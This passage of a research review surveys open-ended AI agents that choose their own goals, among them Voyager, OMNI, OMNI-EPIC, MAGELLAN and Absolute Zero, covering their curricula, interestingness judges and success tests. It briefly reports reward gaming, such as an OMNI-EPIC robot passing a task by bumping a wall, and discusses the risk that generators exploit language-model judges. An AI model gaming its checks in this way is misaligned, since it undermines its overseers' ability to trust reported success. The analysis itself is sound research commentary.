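The comparison with AutoGPT doesn't isolate the value of choosing goals, because AutoGPT chose its own subgoals too. It worked through a plan of subgoals and made a new plan if three in a row had brought no new item. Voyager chose each task after seeing the result of the last one. AutoGPT also had no critic and counted a subgoal as complete whenever the program ran without an error, even if it had achieved nothing.

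Voyager made its first tools much sooner than AutoGPT because of its critic, its curriculum, differences in the prompts, or some combination of these. The skill library and error messages don't account for the gap, since Voyager was almost as fast without the library and AutoGPT also received error messages. The library mattered later, when tasks built on one another. In the exploration runs, only the version with a library made a diamond tool, and it did so only once.

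Stored code can also help when an agent's developers write it themselves. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents for the physical world, describes one example, the Minecraft agent Odyssey. Its library holds 40 basic skills and 183 that combine others, some of them carried over from Voyager. Without the library, a small, 8-billion-parameter model mostly failed to write working code for exploring the world. GPT-4 could do much more without a library, which suggests that stored skills matter most when the model is weak.

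### What Voyager started with

Voyager chose its own tasks, but the researchers set its overall aim of discovering diverse things and then scored it on how many different items it found. In the prompt, they also advised it to look for rare resources and make better equipment, which would help raise that score.

GPT-4 had also learned about Minecraft in training, since the web is full of guides to the game. *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how language models discover tools, argues that results from such familiar settings may not carry over to real discovery. It uses the example of Voyager trying to obtain rotten flesh, which players usually get by killing zombies. The agent has to find a zombie and recognise that zombies drop rotten flesh. A new player would have to learn the second fact by playing, while GPT-4 could have learned it in training. The prompt for Voyager's critic even included this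 fact, in an example that treats rotten flesh as proof that the player has killed a zombie.

The programming interface made the game easier as well. Voyager controls its player through Mineflayer, a JavaScript library that reports which blocks and creatures are nearby and can find a path to them, so GPT-4 never has to interpret an image or press a key. When the player dies, it keeps its items, which human players normally lose. Wang and colleagues say a direct comparison with agents that play from the screen would be unfair. *WISE* (2026), which tests a different Minecraft agent, excludes Voyager from its comparison as "API-privileged".

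Voyager's results show that the right loop of tasks, code and checks can turn knowledge into working behaviour. Many Minecraft guides explain how to make an iron pickaxe, but ReAct and Reflexion never made even a wooden one. The results are much weaker evidence that an agent can find worthwhile goals in a world it knows nothing about.

### Voyager with eyes, and a village of agents

Smyth and Suglia (2025), in *VoyagerVision*, replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that can also read images. They first tested it without images, changing the prompts only as much as the new model required. It did worse than the original, taking 11 iterations on average to make its first wooden pickaxe, compared with 6, and 19 to make its first stone pickaxe, compared with 11. Only two of the three runs made an iron pickaxe within 30 iterations, whereas all three original runs had done so, in 21 on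 average. Smyth and Suglia suspect, but did not test, that the prompts suited GPT-4 better. Adding screenshots made little difference.

They then rewrote the prompts to encourage building, which the original prompts had forbidden. The player's goal was now to "build as many diverse things as possible". In 12 runs of 50 iterations each, the agent built an average of 2.75 different structures and succeeded in 39% of its building tasks. Few of the structures were complicated.

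In a separate test, Smyth and Suglia assigned the structures and checked the critic's verdicts by hand. The agent built poles in 7 of 10 attempts but walls in only 2. Over all 50 attempts, the critic reported 20 successes, 2 of which were false.

Changing some instructions and adding screenshots turned an agent that collected items into one that built structures. Both agents chose their own tasks, but the researchers could decide what kind of tasks those were without retraining the model. This is a simple form of designer control, though VoyagerVision doesn't test whether it would last if the agent could rewrite its own instructions.

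*Project Sid* (2024), a report from the company Altera, puts many agents in Minecraft at once. Each agent has ten modules that run at the same time, including one that generates goals and another that compares an action's expected result with its actual result. In one experiment, 25 agents started too far apart to meet and were told to explore and gather items. After 30 minutes they had an average of 17 different items each. Some had fewer than 5 and others had 30 to 40, largely because of where they started. In four hours, a group of 49 agents together collected about 320 different items, roughly a third of all items in the game.

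The best agents collected more than 70 items, more than Voyager did, but according to the report the two results should not be compared directly. Voyager had information about more of the blocks around it, kept its items when it died, and had a limit on iterations instead of time.

In another experiment, 30 agents with the same personality lived in one village and shared the goal of surviving together and making the village efficient. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent set itself a new social goal, such as mining oak planks for a shelter, based partly on what it thought the others were trying to do. The agents settled into roles such as farmer, miner and guard. Without the module for understanding other agents, their roles were all similar and kept changing.

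When the researchers changed the shared goal to creating a warlike or an artistic village, the agents took on different roles. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the warlike villages, and curators and collectors only in the artistic ones. As in VoyagerVision, people influenced the agents' choices by changing their overall goal. *Project Sid* acknowledges that its agents lack robust drives of their own, such as curiosity or survival.

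### What later agents kept

The skill library has spread further than the self-made curriculum. *EvoSkill* (2026) traces the idea from Voyager to Agent Skills, an open format in which each skill is a folder with written instructions and sometimes programs. Tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, use this format. An agent sees a short summary of each skill and opens the full instructions only when it needs them, so it can have many skills without filling its context. But people still write most of these skills. People also now assign Voyager's tasks to other agents as a test. *PEAM* (2026) tests other Minecraft agents on 11 fixed tasks, many from Voyager's tech tree, and scores them with Voyager's verifier.

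Some systems still set their own tasks. *SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an agent that plays many different games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse, without access to hidden information about the game. When the agent is learning a new game, one model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another model scores the results. DeepMind reports that the agent can learn new skills this way without further human demonstrations.

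SIMA 2 lacks one of Voyager's advantages, the programming interface. Its developers trained a Gemini model on recordings of people playing games. Unlike Voyager, which keeps its model frozen and stores skills in a library, SIMA 2 changes its weights through practice. It also has knowledge from Gemini's training, so its developers tested it on ASKA, a 2024 Viking survival game that is less familiar than Minecraft.

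*When the World Is the Test Suite* describes RATs, a robotics system in which a team of agents proposes its own practice tasks and turns successful programs into a library that other agents can use. ASPIRE, another robot system in the review, is stricter and requires a new verifier agent to repeat a success before other agents can use the program. That would catch a lucky result, but it might miss Voyager's plank bug, since the verifier repeats the original task and might also start with a log in its inventory.

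### Beating the game without a curriculum

Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, took the opposite approach to Voyager by giving four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents used Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model and controlled their players through Mineflayer. The researchers supplied no curriculum, skill library or advice about the game. The agents killed the dragon after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. When Voyager chose its own tasks, it made a diamond tool in only one of three runs.

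The agents worked out the intermediate steps themselves. To find the underground portal to the dragon, one agent threw two magic eyes, which fly towards the portal, then tracked both flights and calculated where their paths would cross. The estimate was 43 metres off. The agents also built their own collection of code, including 42 helper functions. One function that fixed a crafting problem appeared in 655 programs, written by all four agents. Their general instructions were to make reusable tools and share what they learned, but did not specify which tools to make.

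These steps were subgoals of an assigned goal, so the run doesn't show what the agents would choose for themselves, but it does show that a strong model can work through a long series of dependent tasks without a separate system to propose the next one. The agents pursued the assigned goal through hundreds of deaths. In the day or so that the session continued after the dragon died, they ran only 56 more programs and showed little sign of taking up another goal on the same scale.

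The model already knew a lot about Minecraft, as Faldor and colleagues point out, but it didn't always use that knowledge promptly. The agents couldn't kill the dragon because ten crystals kept restoring its health, but they didn't work this out until about 21 hours into the run, nearly eight hours after they had opened the portal to the dragon. There was only one run, at the game's Easy setting. Faldor and colleagues mention two other AI projects that recently killed the dragon. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, and the other ran in a fixed world at the Peaceful setting. People had supplied more of the solution in both projects.

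### Whether the curriculum's effect holds for newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Voyager's curriculum experiment with a newer model, so the 93% figure still comes only from the original study. Wang and colleagues reran the complete agent with a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and found roughly the same performance. Smyth and Suglia tested GPT-4o but kept the self-made curriculum in every open-ended run, so their results can't show what would have happened without it.

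Assigning tasks at random would probably do less harm now. GPT-4 had four rounds to complete each task, and it often needed several to make a simple tool. A model that can start with no items and get to the Ender Dragon could also work out the steps to a diamond sword, so getting that task first would hurt it less. A better model might also propose better tasks, but only a new experiment could show whether choosing its own tasks helps it.

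## Experiments that let a language model judge what is interesting

Voyager's prompt asked GPT-4 for novel and interesting tasks. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4's choices only by replacing the whole curriculum, so their results don't show how much the judgement of interestingness contributed by itself. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) measured that contribution in agents that learn from scratch by reinforcement. OMNI ("open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness") finds the tasks on which an agent's success rate is changing, then asks a language model which of them are worth practising. The second step is meant to filter out skills that are learnable but pointless, such as arranging silverware in slightly new ways.

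### Why the researchers didn't write a formula

Researchers had already tried many formulas for novelty, diversity and curiosity. Zhang and colleagues argue that such formulas go wrong once a system optimises them, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a system rewarded for novelty can produce many solutions that differ only on the surface. The team turned to language models because people write about what they find interesting or boring, and the models learn from that text.

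Earlier in 2023, Du and colleagues had used a language model to guide exploration in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. Their method, ELLM, rewards an agent for reaching goals that the model suggests as plausible in the agent's current situation. If the agent is standing next to a tree, the model might suggest chopping it down. Zhang and colleagues say that OMNI differs by accounting for what the agent has already learned.

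### How OMNI filters a task list

OMNI first tests the agent on every task at regular intervals and weights each task by the agent's absolute learning progress on it. It magnifies changes at low success rates, so that a rise from 1% to 5% counts nearly 40 times as much as a rise from 81% to 85%. It also corrects for luck by comparing the agent with one that acts at random.

A language model then sorts the tasks into interesting and boring, and OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. The table uses invented numbers to show how this would work for six tasks in a game like Minecraft.

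| Task | Success rate | Share of practice before filtering | Label | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 90% | 5% | Interesting | 12% |
| Collect 2 wood | 70% | 20% | Boring | Under 0.1% |
| Collect 3 wood | 50% | 25% | Boring | Under 0.1% |
| Place a table | 40% | 20% | Interesting | 50% |
| Place 2 tables | 15% | 15% | Boring | Under 0.1% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 5% | 15% | Interesting | 37% |

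OMNI starts with the task that has the highest success rate, collecting wood, and labels it interesting because there is nothing to compare it with. It then prompts the model to judge the remaining tasks, given that the agent can collect wood. The model rejects collecting 2 or 3 wood. Placing a table now has the highest success rate of the unlabelled tasks, so OMNI adds it to the interesting list and prompts the model again. This time the model rejects placing 2 tables, which leaves only the pickaxe. Without this filtering, the three near-duplicates would have taken up 60% of the agent's practice.

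In this procedure, "interesting" mostly means "different from the tasks already on the list". Collecting wood is still labeled interesting even though the agent has almost mastered it. The task gets a small share of practice only because the agent's learning progress on it is low.

### What OMNI's agents learned

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with choosing them by learning progress alone. They ran each method ten times in each of three environments.

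Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, which the researchers simplified by removing the need to eat and fight. Its task list had 15 tasks that they counted as interesting, 90 repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 placeholders for tasks far beyond the agent's ability, which it always failed. BabyAI is a grid of small rooms with keys, balls, boxes and doors. Its 1,364 tasks are sequences of up to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. AI2-THOR is a realistic three-dimensional kitchen with no fixed task list, where GPT-4 proposed the tasks and wrote a success test for each.

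The table shows the median number of tasks each agent learned. A task counted as learned once the agent's success rate reached 20% in the first two environments or 60% in the kitchen.

| Task set | Random tasks | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks and repeats (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only (15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI (1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
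| Kitchen (no fixed number) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The Crafter result is the strongest of the three, because all the agents faced the same tasks. OMNI's agents learned more of the repeats, about 68 compared with 46, although they hardly practised them. Getting better at collecting wood presumably made it easier to collect five pieces.

In BabyAI, OMNI doubled the number of tasks learned, but every agent still performed poorly. Across all tasks, the average success rate was 0.75% with OMNI and 0.59% with learning progress alone.

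The kitchen result is weaker evidence about interestingness than it appears. The two alternatives practised tasks that a program had assembled at random, such as one that combined breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and slicing bread. GPT-4 was instructed to propose tasks that were learnable as well as interesting, so OMNI's agents also had easier tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested each agent only on tasks its own method had used, so the 13 tasks and the 2 tasks come from different lists.

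GPT-4's success tests in the kitchen could also be looser than its task descriptions. For the task "Slice the potato with the knife", the test checked that the agent had seen the potato and the knife and that the potato was then sliced. It didn't check that the agent had used the knife.

### How good the model's judgement was

To check the language model's choices, Zhang and colleagues built a judge by hand that always gave the answers they considered right. In Crafter, it accepted the 15 interesting tasks and rejected everything else. OMNI performed almost as well with the language model as with this judge. The researchers take this as a sign that language models capture much of what people find interesting, but they alone had decided which tasks were interesting.

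The main Crafter test was also easy. The prompt gave GPT-3 three worked examples, each of which labeled all versions of a mastered task as boring, whatever the number. GPT-3 only had to apply the same rule to the 90 repeats. Zhang and colleagues also tried a much simpler judge, which grouped task descriptions by the similarity of their embeddings and rejected any task in the same group as one already on the list. In shorter runs with the same kinds of task, this judge did as well as the language model.

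The language model did better once the researchers added 105 compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The embedding judge treated some of these as new because their descriptions were long and unusual. GPT-3 could recognise that an agent with both of the skills in a compound task had little to gain from combining them. With GPT-3 as judge, the agents learned 11 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 for learning progress alone. This result is better evidence of judgement than the main test, since the worked examples contained no compound tasks.

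GPT-3 did worse with synonyms. It rejected "gather wood" for an agent that could already "collect wood", but the agent didn't understand English and had to learn the two phrases as if they were unrelated. OMNI learned 307 tasks in this test, hardly more than the 302 for learning progress alone. When Zhang and colleagues explained the agent's limitation in the prompt, the total rose to 393, about the same as with the hand-built judge.

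The model had judged what would be interesting for a human-like learner. The mistake did less harm than the totals suggest, because the agents learned the same number of interesting tasks, 66 of 90, before and after the correction. Their average success on those tasks rose from 56% to 62%, and the rest of the gain came from repeats.

### OMNI-EPIC writes the world as well as the goal

OMNI could only choose tasks that its environment allowed. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed much of that restriction by having a language model write the environment too. Their agent is a simulated R2D2 robot that can move forwards or backwards, turn, jump or do nothing. The system works in a loop:

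1. An archive stores every task the robot has learned or failed, starting from three that the researchers wrote.
2. The task generator, a language model, reads a small group of similar tasks from the archive and proposes a new one that should be learnable and interesting.
3. A language model writes the task as a Python program, including the objects, the reward and a separate success test.
4. An interestingness model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds too little.
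5. The robot practises the task, starting from what it learned on the most similar task it has solved.
6. The success test decides whether the robot has learned the task. If not, the language model can change the environment or the reward and let it try again. After a set number of attempts, the task goes into the archive as a failure.

The system checks twice whether a task is interesting because the generator receives only part of the archive and may propose a task that isn't new. Faldor and colleagues compare the second check to a researcher searching the literature after having an idea. They also expect a model to be better at judging a task than at inventing one.

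In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the interestingness model rejected one. The robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the generator proposed a bridge with both, which the robot also learned to cross. After the robot failed to cross an area full of obstacles, the generator proposed a version with fewer obstacles.

Faldor and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see how many tasks the robot would still learn.

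| Version | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| Generator sees random tasks instead of similar ones | 5 |
| Generator doesn't see failed tasks | 7 |
| Prompt doesn't ask for tasks at a suitable difficulty | 0 |

These appear to be single runs, so the exact numbers mean little, but it is notable that a generator prompted only for interesting tasks produced none the robot could learn. In a separate comparison with five repetitions, robots that built on earlier training succeeded at a median of 63% of tasks, compared with 37% for robots that started each task from scratch.

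The success tests were a weak point. Fifty people judged whether the robot had completed its tasks, and their verdicts agreed with the program's 72.7% of the time. In one task, the robot was supposed to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The code counted any contact with the wall as success, so the robot could pass by driving into the side. This test made an interesting task trivial, and the second check for interest did not catch the problem, even though the interestingness model receives the code as well as the description.

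### More varied tasks or a more capable agent

Faldor and colleagues tested how much interestingness matters by removing both the request for interesting tasks and the second check. The first of their two measures converts each task's description and code into an embedding, places it on a two-dimensional grid and counts how many squares the tasks occupy. The full system's tasks occupied more squares than the reduced version's. The researchers call the difference statistically significant, but they ran each version only three times, and the exact form of their test can't produce a p-value below 0.05 with so few runs.

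This measure can also count unusual wording as variety, as the embedding judge did with compound tasks. No robot practised any tasks in these runs, because Faldor and colleagues saved computing time by assuming that it would succeed at every one. One task was to clear a construction site by picking up bricks, metal and planks and putting them in the right bins, although the robot has no way to pick anything up. The code counts an object as picked up when the robot touches it, and as put away when it then touches the right bin.

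The second measure did involve training robots, in five runs of each version. It counts tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually solved, and that a language model rated as interesting compared with those already solved. The full system again scored higher. But the comparison is partly circular, because a language model rated both versions' tasks for interestingness, and only the full system had prompted a language model for interesting tasks.

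Neither measure shows that interesting tasks produce a more capable robot. OMNI-EPIC trains a separate network for each task, and Faldor and colleagues say they have no evidence that these networks can do other tasks. A direct test would train one robot per version on that version's tasks, then test both robots on tasks that appear in neither list. OMNI's Crafter experiment came closer to this because it trained a single agent per run and scored all methods on the same list of tasks.

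### Whether a language-model judge can be exploited

Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness, including their own, to show flaws once a system optimises against it, in line with Goodhart's law. They write that if someone trained a task generator to produce whatever the model rates as interesting, its judgements might become unreliable.

Neither paper ran that experiment. OMNI rewarded its agents for completing tasks, not for getting the model's approval. The task list in Crafter and BabyAI was also fixed, so no part of the system could invent tasks to get that approval. OMNI-EPIC selects a little more strongly for its judge's approval, because the generator keeps proposing tasks until one passes. If the judge sometimes overrates tasks with elaborate descriptions, those tasks will pass more often. But this selection was weak in the run above, which had only one rejection.

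A language model avoids some mistakes that a formula makes, as the compound tasks showed, but it still works from criteria that somebody wrote. One version of the OMNI-EPIC prompt asks for tasks that are "useful according to humans", fun to watch and set among many diverse objects. A generator trained to satisfy that prompt could fill its worlds with objects the robot never needs, much as an agent rewarded for novelty can produce superficial variations.

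As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose having people rate the model's judgements and retraining it as often as necessary. They suggest that the same feedback, from people or from another AI, could make the system less likely to choose dangerous tasks. Both uses depend on people noticing when the model's judgements are wrong.

### From interesting tasks to useful ones

Later systems use language models in similar ways. *SIMA 2* cites OMNI in describing its task setter, a Gemini model that can follow the agent's performance during an episode and favour tasks that look interesting and likely to bring learning progress. Nachkov and colleagues' agent proposes tasks without a separate check for interest, and its choices depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It produced the most varied tasks when it saved each task with its actions and their outcome. Like OMNI-EPIC's archive, these records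 gave the model something to compare new ideas with.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) argues that many earlier measures describe what a system has already learned, but a self-improving system needs to predict, before using much computing power, what it will learn. Learning progress has this limitation because it assumes that a task on which the agent recently improved will keep helping. A language model can make predictions about tasks the agent has never tried.

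Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, asked a model for that kind of prediction. They criticise methods like OMNI for judging each task separately and ignoring how practice on one task affects others. Before training starts, their language model estimates how much learning each task would help with other tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value of task $m$ as preparation is then

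$$D(m) = \sum_{t \neq m} w(t)\,\max_{p}\Big[\kappa^{|p|}\prod_{(s,u)\in p} C(s,u)\Big]$$

Here $w(t)$ is the importance of a later task $t$, $C(s,u)$ is the model's estimate of how much task $s$ helps with task $u$, and $p$ is a chain of $|p|$ such steps from $m$ to $t$. The factor $\kappa$ reduces the value of long chains. The sum leaves out any later task that the agent has already mastered.

Suppose collecting 64 wood is the only task that matters, and it has an importance of 1. The model estimates that collecting 16 wood helps with collecting 32 at a strength of 0.9, that collecting 32 helps with collecting 64 at a strength of 0.8, and $\kappa$ is 0.9. Collecting 32 wood is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and collecting 16 is worth 0.9² × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.58. The method multiplies the agent's learning progress on a task by a combination of this value and the task's own importance. It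 also reserves a tenth of practice for tasks that the agent has rarely or never completed but should now be ready to learn, according to the model.

Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method on 256 goals in Craftax, a larger game related to Crafter. In one experiment, they picked one goal as the target and let the agent practise the others as preparation. The table shows the average success rate on three targets over five runs.

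| Target | Learning progress alone | With the model's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Have 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

For a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended at about the same level, but the new one reached that level sooner. Agents that practised only the target had no success on any of the four by the end.

Using learning progress alone was a serious disadvantage here because only the target mattered. Until the agent made progress on the target, this method provided no basis for choosing one preparatory goal over another. When all 256 goals mattered equally, the model's estimates sped up early learning a little but made almost no difference by the end. They helped more when the agent could reuse behaviour learned for other goals as steps, raising average success from 25.5% to 31.3%.

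The wood target shows a limit of OMNI's filter. The successful agents spent much of their practice collecting smaller amounts of wood, and no method that ignored the value of preparation reached 64. Under OMNI's prompt, such repeats count as boring. That did no harm in Crafter, where the largest amount was 10, but it could remove the smaller tasks an agent needs to practise before it can collect a much larger amount. Pappalardo and colleagues could tell which repeats were useful because they had already chosen the target, whereas an agent that sets its own goals would first have to decide that 64 pieces of wood were worth having.

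## Experiments that choose goals by learning progress or difficulty

LMA3, the cooking agent from 2023, collected about 9,000 goals without tracking whether it was improving at any of them. Colas and colleagues suggested improving it by having the agent monitor its success rate or learning progress. Researchers have since built agents that do this, and others have trained language models on problems the models write themselves, rewarding them for writing problems of the right difficulty. All of these systems need a reliable test of success, because an agent that misjudges what it has achieved will also be wrong about what it is learning.

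### What LMA3 gained from its own goals

LMA3's kitchen was identical in every episode, so replaying a stored sequence of actions always gave the same result. A stored goal therefore failed mainly when the judge had been wrong to accept it. Colas and colleagues measured mastery by testing each agent on samples of 200 goals, but they used the same ChatGPT judge as in training, so the study has no independent count of how many of the 9,000 goals an agent could reach.

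A separate test used 69 goals that the researchers wrote by hand, such as frying a red apple or opening the fridge. After training, they searched each agent's stored sequences for ones that achieved these goals, and a program checked the results.

| Version | Share of the 69 goals reached |
|---|---|
| LMA3 | 98% |
| Simple examples in the relabeller's prompt | 99% |
| Simple examples, no goal generator | 98% |
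| Simple examples, no step-by-step reasoning in the prompts | 96% |
| Agent given the 69 goals from the start | 100% |

Removing the goal generator made almost no difference, and an agent that was given the goals did at least as well. Most of the goals take only a few actions, though, so the test could show little difference between versions. The hardest goal was to prepare the recipe in the kitchen's cookbook. Two of the five full LMA3 runs achieved it, as did three of the five runs with simple examples.

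The versions of LMA3 differed more in the variety of goals they collected. The generator increased this variety only slightly. The abstract examples in the relabeller's prompt increased it more, and removing step-by-step reasoning reduced it sharply. Most of the variety seems to have come from the relabeller's descriptions of what the agent had already done, with little from the generator's proposals for what to do next.

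The judge wrongly passed 9% of failed runs and wrongly failed 9% of successful ones, so the share of its passes that are wrong depends on how often the agent succeeds. In the sample, 56 of 100 runs were real successes, so about 7% of the passes would be wrong. If only one run in ten succeeded, as might happen with harder goals, almost half of the passes would be wrong, because there would be more failures to misjudge. LMA3 also kept only the shortest sequence for each goal, so a short run that the judge wrongly passed could replace a longer one that worked.

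### Why counting successes breaks down

The simplest way to measure learning progress is to count successes separately for each goal. In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), the counting method kept the last 100 attempts at each goal and compared the newer half with the older half. The agent had 25,000 goals and 500,000 training episodes, an average of 20 attempts per goal, so most goals would never reach 100 attempts.

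Counting also misses improvement on a goal that comes from practising other goals. An agent that has practised growing carrots may have become better at growing tomatoes, but its record on tomatoes won't change until it tries to grow them again.

OMNI avoided this problem by testing its agent on every task at regular intervals. Testing each of 25,000 goals once would take 25,000 episodes, and Gaven and colleagues' evaluation methods repeated their tests after every 1,000 episodes of training. Another solution is to have an expert sort the goals into groups and measure progress for each group. This takes little computation, but the expert has to know in advance which goals belong together, and an agent that invents goals will produce some that fit no group.

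### Predicting success from the wording of a goal

MAGELLAN replaces the separate records with one predictor. A small language model converts the goal and a description of the scene into a list of numbers. A small added network uses those numbers to compute $C(g)$, an estimate of the probability that the agent will reach goal $g$.

The predictor learns from the agent's 5,000 most recent episodes. If $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, training reduces the error

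$$-\big[r \log C(g) + (1-r)\log(1-C(g))\big]$$

When the agent succeeds, a prediction of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3, so the error is largest when a prediction is confident and wrong. Goals with similar meanings come to have similar lists of numbers, so a result on one goal also changes the predictions for similar goals.

To measure progress, MAGELLAN saves copies of the predictor as training goes on. It then gives the same goal to the current copy and to the oldest one it still has:

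$$\widehat{LP}(g) = |C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)|$$

The table shows how this might look with invented numbers.

| Goal and scene | Earlier prediction | Current prediction | Estimated progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the carrot seed, which is there | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow the cow, with water and a carrot seed | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Grow the giraffe, with water and a carrot seed | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
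| Grow the cow, with no water | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

If the agent had never tried to grow a giraffe, a counter would have no data on that goal, but MAGELLAN would estimate almost as much progress for it as for growing a cow. The agent picks some goals at random and the rest in proportion to these estimates. The random share starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

The language model's original representation of which goals are similar was not good enough. When Gaven and colleagues froze the model and trained only the small network on top, the agents learned nothing harder than growing plants. They progressed to growing herbivores when the predictor shared its trainable weights with the part of the agent that chooses actions. Only agents with separate weights for predicting and for choosing actions learned every type of goal.

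### What happened in Little-Zoo

Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text game they designed for the test. The agent grows a plant by giving it water, a herbivore by feeding it a grown plant, and a carnivore by feeding it a grown herbivore. Grasping an object takes two actions, and growing a carnivore takes at least ten.

Each goal combines an instruction with a scene, which gives almost 20 million goals. Most are impossible. "Grow desk" can never succeed, and "grow coyote" fails if the scene has no water, no plant or no herbivore. The researchers drew 25,000 of these goals, of which 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% growing herbivores and 0.1% growing carnivores. An agent choosing at random would practise growing carnivores about once in a thousand episodes.

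The MAGELLAN paper compared its method with three other ways of choosing goals: choosing at random, counting successes for each goal, and counting successes for each expert-defined group of goals. Each method had eight runs. The agent was a language model with 248 million parameters, very small by current standards, trained with reinforcement learning.

MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups that reached a success rate of 90% on every type of goal. The version with expert groups learned faster. The experts had put all the impossible goals in one of five groups, so a random draw among the groups picked an impossible goal a fifth of the time, compared with four fifths of the time for MAGELLAN's random draws.

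The researchers also compared each method's predictions with the agent's real success rates on goals it had never seen. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of goal | MAGELLAN | Count per goal | Count per expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

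Counting got a perfect score in the last row only because it assumes a success rate of zero for any new goal, and its agents never learned to grow carnivores. The other two methods overestimated how well the agents' skill with carnivores would carry over to new scenes.

In a last experiment, Gaven and colleagues stopped one MAGELLAN run at ten different points, replaced all the goals with unseen ones and continued training with each of the four methods. When the agent was in the middle of learning about carnivores, MAGELLAN found the new carnivore goals and the agent kept learning, about as well as with the method that used expert groups. Late in training, agents that switched to random choice or per-goal counting lost some of their skill and did not regain it within 50,000 episodes. MAGELLAN had no advantage when the agent was making no progress on any goal, because it had nothing to generalise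 from. All the new goals were of the same types as the old ones, so the experiment doesn't show how MAGELLAN would perform on a new type of goal.

These results are good evidence that a language model can learn to estimate its own progress across thousands of goals, but weaker evidence that progress is the best thing to estimate, because none of the other methods used the same predictor to choose goals of medium difficulty. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from a small model in a controlled game. People also supplied the goals and the success test, so the agent only chose which goals to practise.

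### Inventing the goals and reusing the skills

In *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Pourcel, Carta and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes each goal as code that computes the reward, using estimates of how difficult and how learnable the goal will be. A single agent then practises these goals, chosen by learning progress, whereas OMNI-EPIC trained a separate network for each task. In preliminary experiments, the method produced a larger share of learnable goals than a version of OMNI-EPIC adapted to the same kind of agent.

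*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a related method in which a language model writes code for practice versions of the game Craftax. Agents trained this way earned 17% more reward on average than those trained with the strongest alternative, and won some late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods never won.

Inventing harder goals is of little use if each one takes far longer to learn than the last. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by turning every mastered goal into a single step. A 7-billion-parameter language model, Mistral 7B, breaks a goal into skills, and a small, fast network carries out each skill with basic actions. To place a table, for example, the language model might first call a wood-gathering skill twice. Once the whole sequence works, the small network trains on it, and "place table" becomes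 a skill that the language model can call when the goal is to make a pickaxe.

In a simplified version of Crafter, HERAKLES used MAGELLAN to choose its goals from a fixed set of ten. Carta and colleagues compared it with POAD, in which the language model picks every basic action, and FuN, an older two-level method whose subgoals are points in a learned numerical space. After training, HERAKLES made a wooden pickaxe in 93% of attempts, compared with 10% for FuN and 0% for POAD. It also made a wooden sword, which it had never practised, in 69% of attempts, while the other two almost never made one.

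In the comparison, each method made 30,000 upper-level decisions. Each decision was one game action for POAD but could be a whole skill for HERAKLES, so HERAKLES probably took many more actions in the game. FuN had been adapted to use the same kind of curriculum as HERAKLES, so its failure is better evidence that agents benefit from reusing skills than that they benefit from choosing goals.

### Models that write their own exercises

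Language models also learn to solve math and programming problems through reinforcement learning. This usually requires thousands of problems collected by people, with answers that a program can check. *Codeplay* (Teodorescu, Colas and colleagues) proposed having one agent set programming problems for another to solve. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave both jobs to one model, which learns them at the same time.

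Every problem consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output. Take a program that sorts a list and returns its two smallest numbers. With the input 5, 1, 4 it returns 1, 4. The model can practise on this in three ways:

- Deduction: given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, it finds an input that would produce it. Any list whose two smallest numbers are 1 and 4 is correct.
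- Induction: given several inputs with their outputs and a short description, it writes the program, which must also work on pairs it hasn't seen.

The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. For each new problem, the proposer receives a few earlier ones and an instruction to write something different. Python runs the proposed program to check that it works and to find the right answer. The system rejects programs that use certain sensitive packages or whose output differs between two runs.

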